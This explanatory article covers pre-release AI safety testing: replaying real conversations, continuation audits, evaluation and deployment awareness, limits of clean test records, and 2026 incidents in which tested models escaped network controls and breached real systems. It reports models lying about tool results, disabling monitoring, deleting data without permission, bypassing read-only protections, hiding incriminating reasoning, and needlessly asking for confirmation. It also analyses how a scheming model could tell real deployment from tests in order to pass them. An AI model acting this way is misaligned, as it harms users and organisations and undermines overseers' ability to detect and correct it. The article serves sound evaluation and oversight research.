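Replay also removes most of what a discriminator could use in the distinguishing game. The user's messages are real, so the remaining differences come from changes in people's requests since the recording, the old model's replies earlier in the conversation, simulated tools, and the removal of personal details. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, that removing personal details may also have caused graders to wrongly flag some statements as fabricated.

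The researchers replayed only one response per conversation, because the user's later recorded messages answer the old model and may not fit the new one's response. The shopkeeper's real next message might name her time zone because the old model asked for it. If the new model doesn't ask, a simulator has to write her next message, which brings back all the problems of simulated users. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Replay can still catch misbehaviour late in a long conversation, since many prefixes are long, but the old model wrote the earlier replies in them.

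### Whether the new model notices

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 on its real conversations, replays of those conversations, and traditional tests. The traditional tests included alignment tests, coding benchmarks and a mathematics competition.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% | About 5.1% |
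| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8%, alignment tests only | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate |
| The reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate |

The 5.1% comes from *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the study. A discriminator with these rates would be right 49.9% of the time when distinguishing real conversations from replayed ones, and about 97% of the time when distinguishing real conversations from traditional tests.

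The traditional tests were easy to spot mainly because of their format. The copy of GPT-5.2 often cited exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

This was a favourable case for replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, with users from the same period. The discriminator also had to separate tests from real use in general, and one trained specifically to tell replays from originals might have found differences that this one missed. Still, the contrast with the traditional tests is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

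### How accurate the forecasts were

The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned. Most were rare, so the table shows how often seven of the 20 occurred per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
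|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI reports that, across three releases, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. They separated common failures from rare ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates. Repeating the previous model's rates can also do this, so the researchers compared replay with two simpler methods.

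An alternative method, already used in OpenAI's system cards, tests each new model on difficult prompts, which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers only disallowed content. When the real rate of a behaviour had changed by at least half between releases, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the six misses were ties, because the extremism prompts drew no bad answers from either model and so couldn't indicate a direction. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

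Williams and colleagues also compared replay with the assumption that nothing would change. They had registered in advance the hypothesis that replay would forecast better for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score depends on how surprising the real number of cases would be if the forecast were correct, so common behaviours count for more. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the better average score.

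Replay predicted better than assuming no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, but for only three of the other nine. Assuming no change is hard to improve on when rates change little. A developer cares most about the large changes, but doesn't know before the release which behaviours will have them. A method that makes errors in predicting stable rates will also raise false alarms.

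The registered comparison with the difficult prompts favoured replay (p = 0.047), but it doesn't cleanly confirm replay's advantage. The researchers found a mistake in the prompt-based estimates after they had seen the real rates, and correcting it reduced replay's lead. They also improved the replay software and revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the results.

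The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall about sixfold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but it tripled. A developer who relied on that forecast would have believed the problem was nearly solved.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' requests were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay environment. This difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the real product. They say they have since fixed it, but new forecasts have not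 yet confirmed that the fix works.

Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the audit can discover new misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran the audit on a replay for that model, the audit found it. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew it was there.

### When a response depends on the outside world

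Replay is much harder when the model acts on a computer. Suppose that in the recorded session the old model opened the shopkeeper's import script and repaired it, but the new model first looks up last night's orders on the payment company's server. The recording has no response to that request, and the server's contents have changed since. The tester could connect the new model to the live server, but the unreleased model might then issue refunds, causing the kind of damage that the test should warn about.

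*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) accepts this limit in its simulation tests for customer-service agents. The agent gets the real tool definitions, but any tool that can change something returns an invented response in the right format. Read-only tools, such as searches of a help library, may stay connected. The method runs 100 sessions in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before they affected any customers. It can't show what happens in the systems behind the tools, such as whether a refund the agent issues in one step appears correctly in the next.

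Williams and colleagues instead tried to make the invented responses match what the real tools would have returned. A second language model, the tool simulator, writes each response with four aids:

| Aid | What the tool simulator can do with it | In the shopkeeper's session |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | Repeat the recorded response to an identical call and adapt it for a similar one | The new model lists the folder, as the old one did, and gets the same list |
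| The codebase as it was at the time, in a sealed container | Run commands that don't need the network | The new model opens a file that the old one never touched |
| A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions | See what a tool's responses usually look like | An error from the payment company has the right wording |
| Read-only access to network services | Find out what a request would probably have returned | The tool simulator looks up the order, but nobody can refund it |

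The original session also records failures, such as a brief service outage. These are worth reproducing because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

The researchers tested the aids on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 continued each session from the last user message. A discriminator built on GPT-5.4 then received the shared prefix with the real and replayed continuations, and had to pick the real one. It picked the replayed one in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid helped on its own, and the gains seemed to add up.

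By comparison, sessions invented from scratch had win rates of 6% to 26% after critique refinement. The discriminators judging those sessions compared them in full, though, while the discriminators here compared only the final part after an identical opening. To keep the comparison demanding, the researchers alternately improved the instructions for the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, but this also tuned the simulator against that particular discriminator.

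An average win rate may hide a weakness in the most useful aid, the original session. The tool simulator can copy real responses from it when the new model takes the same steps as the old one, but has less to copy when the new model does something the old one never tried. Those sessions are also the most likely to contain new misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful in such cases, but they don't report separate win rates for them.

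When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misalignment were also close to those in the real sessions, which is a better sign.

OpenAI also uses this kind of replay in its safety reports. For GPT-5.5, the replayed version won 47.5% of comparisons. The replays showed slightly more misalignment than those of GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor, including a tendency to start work when the user had only asked a question.

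The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are harder to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With Sol as the discriminator, Astra's replays won 42.6% of comparisons. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol's replays and 0.76% in the original sessions.

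Astra may have noticed something artificial, or it may be more suspicious than earlier models even in real use. The original sessions came from several older models, so they can't show which explanation is right, and OpenAI therefore treats the win rate as better evidence. But the win rate measures what Sol could detect, not what Astra could. Astra's rate of metagaming was almost identical in real and replayed sessions, which supports the explanation that it is more suspicious in general. Measuring how often Astra mentions tests in its own real coding sessions would help show whether that is right.

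Astra's replays contained 34 serious violations, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission, while Sol's contained 73. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer violations than Sol, so stated suspicion of being tested doesn't explain the improvement. The graders may instead have missed more of Astra's violations, because they judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information in its reasoning.

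### Adding a temptation to a real session

Replaying recorded traffic shows only how a model handles requests that users happened to make. A tester who wants to know whether the model would edit a check instead of fixing the script that fails it might have to search thousands of sessions for one where that choice comes up. Several researchers therefore keep the start of a real session and invent only what follows.

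| Method | Real part | Invented part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replay | Everything up to the user's latest message | Tool responses, if the model calls tools |
| LURE | A recorded agentic session | One added request |
| Continuation Audits | The opening of a coding session | Up to three further exchanges, with the user's messages and all tool responses |
| Standard Petri | Nothing | The whole session |

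LURE, a method that Ivanov and Africa published in 2026, adds a single alignment-relevant request to the end of a real session. The tester writes very little, so the target model has little to find suspicious. But some behaviour only appears over several turns, such as how far a model will go to get round an obstacle.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions. For each session and seed instruction, a language model chose a natural place to cut, always at the end of a turn. Petri's simulator then read the session up to the cut and continued it in the same user's tone. Judge models read the whole transcript but scored only the target's actions after the cut.

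The three seed instructions tested whether models go beyond what the user asked for. In one, the target model's credentials fail while it is submitting code, and a colleague's credentials are in a nearby file. In another, the file it needs to edit is read-only. In the third, the user asks only questions and never requests a change. With three target models, this gave 900 sessions.

To measure realism, a judge compared each transcript with 30 other real sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. Ten of the 30 contained misbehaviour by the original agent, so that misbehaviour alone wouldn't identify the test transcript. The continuations had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for sessions that Petri generated from scratch for the same seed instructions.

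As a control, the judge also compared completely real source sessions with other real sessions. It preferred the other sessions slightly more often than not, so 0.43 is a fairer target than 0.50. The 90 continuations came from only ten source sessions, and 92% of the variation in their scores was between sessions, so the result depends on ten independent cases. Lim and Neo's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.040 to +0.015, which suggests that the continuations made little difference to realism as rated by this judge.

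The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that also wrote the simulated continuations, so a stronger model might have spotted more of them. The judge also saw the real prefix along with each continuation, and a long real prefix can make a few weak messages at the end look better than they are. The target model sees the same mixture, so the prefix makes the test more convincing as well as improving the score, but a target that looked closely at the most recent tool responses might still notice a change.

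None of the 900 transcripts contained a clear statement that the session was a test, but five contained a possible suspicion that it was. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, described the read-only file as a possible "test/sandbox mechanism" and an invented file identifier as looking like a "fake mocked value". The rate was no higher than in real sessions, where one of 100 also contained a possible suspicion.

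The method also brought out the behaviour under test. Depending on the model, the target got round the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions with the read-only file. In many of these sessions the target might have taken the protection for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project rule that forbade changing read-only files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got round the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions. This comparison requires the same session with and without one rule, which plain replay can't provide.

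A real prefix doesn't guarantee that the temptation will appear. In some sessions, the target model never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials, and the simulator didn't push it to run one because its instructions were to observe.

Replaying another model's session adds a further problem, because the target might detect that it didn't write the earlier replies and behave differently for that reason, even without identifying the session as a test. Lim and Neo took every prefix from Claude Code, but none of their three targets was a Claude model, and they didn't measure whether this mismatch changed the targets' behavior. OpenAI's replays have a milder version of the problem, since the earlier replies come from older models of the same family.

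### What outsiders can do without private logs

Only a model's developer has recent records of its conversations with users, so outside researchers need a public substitute. Williams and colleagues tested one such substitute, WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve much older versions of ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last user message in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

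The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They can give a rough idea of which failures are common, but they aren't accurate enough for a close comparison between two models.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat to forecast the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in five OpenAI models. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger for the six kinds most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages,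 and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and some of the graders rely on it. Without it, the average forecast for misaligned behaviour was only slightly worse in both analyses. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 flag any misaligned behaviour in 10,000 responses from each of 15 models. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

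The agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists largely of short everyday chats, while Petri invents dangerous situations. A model that behaves well in everyday conversation may also behave well under pressure. But Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, in which case neither ranking would reveal much about rare and serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models.

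SWE-Chat could do for coding agents what WildChat does for chat. It contains 5,851 sessions from 205 public projects, including the agent's tool calls and the resulting code changes. But its users chose to share their sessions and were working on public code. Nobody has yet compared forecasts from it with an AI developer's private records, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

### What old traffic leaves out

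The forecasts apply only to the kinds of conversation that the researchers could replay. They left out conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't handle, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts, use through OpenAI's programming interface and anyone who had opted out of sharing data. If the shopkeeper uploads her order list and asks ChatGPT what is wrong with the dates, her conversation isn't in the sample. For the ChatGPT forecasts, replay therefore left the problem of imitating users' documents unsolved.

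People also change what they ask for when a model improves. A shopkeeper who now asks an agent to repair one script might let a better one run her whole ordering system, and no recorded session would resemble that. In OpenAI's study, changes in users' requests caused much smaller errors than the replay environment did. But the models followed one another within a few months and had broadly similar abilities. Williams and colleagues warn against applying their result to a model with substantially new abilities.

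The rate of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one release to the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers had taken prefixes from a long period to get a broad sample, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

Replaying recorded traffic can miss rare failures unless the sample is very large. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. A developer would need to replay 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One case may not be enough, because the audit still has to identify it as something new.

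For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would find any new misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real responses. It found none, so if that assumption holds, GPT-5.4 probably had no new kind of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 responses. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion responses. In its announcement, OpenAI says replay could measure rates as low as about one in 200,000 messages in its experiments.

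Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and giving each one less weight in the forecast. Finding rare failures would then take fewer replays, provided the situations that cause them appear in the records. The method doesn't help with dangerous situations that are absent from past traffic.

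## Can a safe test look like a deployment with real stakes?

A safe test can't fully match a deployment with real stakes, because a test of a model nobody trusts yet has to limit the harm the model can do, while a useful deployment has to leave it able to do some harm. In 2026, safety researchers called this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. More realistic text, files and tools don't remove it, because the difference is in what the model's actions can cause.

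Suppose the shopkeeper lets her agent refund customers who complain about late orders. In a test, the refund tool returns a confirmation but no money moves, while in her shop the money leaves her account. The two confirmations can be identical, so the model may have no evidence of which situation it is in when it decides. But after a real refund, her bank balance falls, the customer writes back and her accountant asks about the missing money. A tester has to invent these events or end the session before they would happen.

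The difference in stakes between a test and real use becomes a cue only when it affects something the model sees. A test of a single decision can end before the model sees any consequences. A model that runs a business for a month sees many, and it could also do a lot of harm in that role. High-stakes jobs also tend to require more background information, so a model encounters evidence about whether its setting is real just by doing the work properly.

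The difference between a safe test and a deployment with real stakes is a matter of degree. Testers can reduce it by giving the model more real access, but this makes the test more dangerous. The difference also shrinks if companies give the deployed model less access, though the product is then less useful.

### Why nobody can measure the difference directly

The obvious way to find out whether a model treats tests and deployment differently is to observe it in both. A cautious developer won't release a model without making this comparison, but can't observe the model in deployment until it is released. Records from an older model don't solve the problem, because that model may be worse at telling tests from deployment and may never have had the same powers.

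Testers could build one set of sessions that look like tests and another that look like deployment, then compare the model's behaviour. But both sets have to be safe, so a capable model could correctly recognise both as tests and behave well throughout. If a model can't tell the two sets apart, that would show it can't tell real tests from real deployment only if the real task is harder. Testers would need to know how hard the real task is, and a single signal they had overlooked could make it trivial.

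Researchers could run a series of tests from obvious to realistic and look for the point where the model stops noticing that it is being tested. This works if the model is honest, but a model that recognized the more realistic tests and hid it would produce the same results. Probes and searches of a model's reasoning have a similar weakness, because researchers can check them only against the data they have, which include no high-stakes deployment of the new model.

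*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares its forecasts with real rates. This comparison supplies some of the missing data, but too late to inform the decision to release.

A reliable measure of realism is also likely to be hard to find because it would solve much of the alignment problem. A developer who had one could improve its tests until the model couldn't tell them from deployment, then train the model in the same environments to remove almost any bad behaviour that graders could identify. This doesn't prove that no such measure exists, but it is a good reason to distrust one that seems easy to find.

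### Recognising a test and recognising deployment

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests must allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. A later post by Kovařík and colleagues (2026), *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness from deployment awareness, a model's recognition that it is in real use and that its actions matter. Most detection studies measure the two together.

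An earlier draft, *Deployment Awareness*, illustrates the difference with two hypothetical models. The first has harmful goals and misbehaves unless it recognises that it is being tested, which it does in 99% of tests. Out of 1,000 tests, it fails to recognise about ten, and its misbehaviour in those exposes it. The second model misbehaves only when it is certain that a session is real. It never recognises a test, but it does recognise 1% of high-stakes deployments. It passes all 1,000 tests because it is never certain that any of them is real.

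The usual measures of realism rank these two situations the wrong way round. Suppose 99% of test inputs contain something that never occurs in real use, and the rest look exactly like real inputs. The total variation distance is 0.99, and the best possible discriminator is right 99.5% of the time. Suppose instead that 1% of real inputs contain something that never occurs in tests. The distance is then only 0.01, and the best possible accuracy is 50.5%, which most studies couldn't distinguish from guessing. The second set of tests looks nearly perfect by these measures, but it is the one the cautious model can pass with certainty.

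The argument about the factors of RSA-2048 has the same structure, but a model may not need evidence that strong. It may be enough that no tester would have paid to create the situation. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* claims that the situations that matter most are the ones too expensive to stage. One weakness of this claim is that costs fall over time, and a model can't be sure what year it is running in or, therefore, what a tester can afford.

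Recognising deployment is also useful to a model only if it can plan around it, which requires anticipating that tests will come before deployment and that a recognisable opportunity will come later. Kovařík and colleagues report that in May 2026 Claude, GPT and Gemini models, asked how they would act if they were misaligned, mentioned on their own that they might fail to recognise some tests and should be careful. Current models can therefore produce this reasoning when asked such a question, but that is weak evidence that any of them acts on it.

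A model could also end up cautious without any such reasoning. If developers train away all the misbehaviour they can detect, any that remains will be the kind they can't detect. The post compares this to weeds that evolve to look like crops.

In a comment, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's post on metagaming objected that a separate concept of deployment awareness could give false confidence. Developers also monitor deployed models and may train on what they find, so a scheming model's behaviour would depend on whether it could get away with something. A developer might show that its model can't recognise deployment, when the model's behaviour depends on whether it expects anyone to read the logs. Kovařík and colleagues accept most of this. They treat the distinction between tests and deployment as a simplification of two other questions, whether an action could backfire and how much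 it would achieve.

To rule out deployment awareness completely, testers would need a test for every situation the model meets in deployment, and the model would have to be unable to tell each test from the real situation. The post mentions three ways to achieve this, all unattractive: restricting what the deployed model sees, spending an unrealistic amount on testing, or using a less capable model. It notes that only safety-critical situations need such tests, but those are usually the hardest and most expensive to test.

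### What a clean test record can show

Even if a model can't recognise anything, a clean test record leaves room for rare failures. If a model fails in a share p of sessions, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

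| Independent tests, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

A million clean tests can't rule out 3,000 failures, though the true number could be zero. Kovařík and colleagues do the calculation in reverse, starting from a failure rate. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and at a million interactions a day it would then misbehave about 100 times a day. Replaying recorded traffic can also miss rare failures.

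The limit holds only if the tests are independent. A million runs might be 1,000 small variations on each of 1,000 scenarios. If failure depends mainly on the scenario, the tester has closer to 1,000 independent tests than a million, and the limit goes back up to about 3 in 1,000.

It also assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as real use. If they don't, the tester has to add the total variation distance between tests and deployment:

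real failure rate ≤ 3/n + TV

With a million tests, the distance would have to be below 3 in a million to remain the smaller term. The best possible discriminator would then be right at most 50.00015% of the time. An experiment would need about 440 billion trials for an advantage that small to be two standard errors above chance. So no realism study can confirm that invented tests are close enough to deployment to support such a limit. The tester would need some other reason to believe it, such as knowing that the inputs are a random sample of real ones.

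### Letting trusted people look for the difference

The researchers who described the safe-to-dangerous shift have proposed a partial way round the missing data. An untrusted model can't safely explore a real deployment to see whether it differs from a test, but trusted people can. The exercise would run like this:

1. The researchers place a team of trusted people in a series of working environments. Some are tests. Others give the team real powers, such as running jobs on a computer cluster and using the internet.
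2. The team explores each environment, for example by checking whether tools return realistic information, and decides whether it is a test.
3. The researchers label the transcripts of these sessions and use them to train a classifier built on the language model.
4. If neither the team nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, a model of similar ability probably can't either.

The researchers use a classifier because finding evidence and interpreting it are different skills. Human experts may be as good as a model at finding evidence, but language models can infer a surprising amount about where a text came from. The untrusted model might hide what it knows if the researchers simply asked it, so they train it as a classifier instead. This uses the same ability without letting the model act, and they think a model at the level of a human expert probably couldn't resist the training.

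An ordinary discriminator gives only a lower bound on what a model could detect, whereas this human exercise aims for an upper bound. The people in it differ from the model, but several of the differences make the bound more cautious. For example, people notice how long a reply takes and know about events after the model's training data end. A scheming model would search for differences between tests and deployment, while nobody is trying to exploit the differences between the exercise and the model's situation.

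The main drawback is cost, especially when the work requires specialists. The researchers therefore suggest trying cheaper methods first.

| Who explores | Risk | Cost | What the result is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the classifier sees only the prompt) | None | Low | Identifies obviously unrealistic tests |
| An older model already in use | Slight | Fairly low | Stronger, but the older model may not be trying hard |
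| A trusted human team | Low | High | Aims at an upper bound |
| The untrusted new model | Highest | Fairly low | The direct answer |

The researchers think the main gap is that a model might use its sensitivity to text to decide where to look next. The team gets the classifier's help only after it has finished exploring, so it could miss evidence that a model would have looked for. The researchers don't know how much this matters. They also limit the proposal to models at or below roughly the level of human experts, and say that even a successful result would rule out only one of the ways a scheming model could pass its tests.

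A commenter raised the problem that a model may need only one convincing opportunity in a billion deployments. A much smaller number of trials can't show how recognisable the most recognisable deployment will be. If the team examined 500 sessions and was right in exactly half, its true accuracy could still be as high as 54.5%. That corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.09, about 30,000 times the 3 in a million above. Such a result would still be useful evidence about typical sessions, but a cautious model would wait for an unusual one.

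### When tests reached real systems

Several tests in the summer of 2026 had real consequences. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models in its internal cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a test that deliberately allowed internet access.

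Only AISI had chosen open internet access for the sake of realism. It wanted to measure what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. AISI now plans to require a specific justification for internet access in each test. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October. Anthropic has called for broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

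These tests were more dangerous than ordinary deployment in one respect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI both intentionally ran the models without their cyber safeguards. The testers wanted to know what the models could do, and the safeguards would have hidden it.

In these incidents, models also mistook real systems for simulated ones, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries most testers. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, and in July it concluded that Claude had believed this. It revised that view in a later assessment, after finding a fourth incident, and now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers reran parts of one session and made it clearer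 that the environment was real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same until the evidence became unambiguous. AISI says it can't yet be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

Realism therefore carries a risk that the distinguishing game doesn't measure. If simulated systems look exactly like real ones, a model may mistake a real system for a simulation. If it also thinks harm in a simulation doesn't matter, it may then cause real harm.

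Anthropic has since recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one recreated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. AISI has also tested for unsanctioned attacks in simulation and found them more often with GPT-6 Astra than with earlier OpenAI models. Because these tests are safe, they don't establish how the same models would act if the harm were real.

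Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't indicated misalignment this severe. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has added such an exercise, but it expects other gaps remain and calls building representative alignment tests "an open research problem".

### Limited models and low stakes

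The safe-to-dangerous shift matters less if models can't exploit it or if little is at stake. To exploit it, a model would have to recognise a real opportunity, keep to the same plan across sessions that may share no memory, and hide that plan from anyone monitoring its reasoning. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI did see signs of deception, but no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

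Most deployments also can't lead to a catastrophe. The shopkeeper's agent might refund the wrong customer or delete orders that she can restore from a backup. She can tolerate a failure rate of 3 in a million, and a test differs little from her shop because both are fairly safe. A developer can start with deployments like hers, collect real data and extend the model's powers gradually. But each extension is still a smaller shift of the same kind, because the data come from sessions in which the model could do less harm.

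This reassurance weakens as models improve and companies trust them with more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The reassurance also applies least to use inside AI companies and research institutes, where AISI warns that harm may arise when capable agents with privileged access go beyond what anyone authorised.
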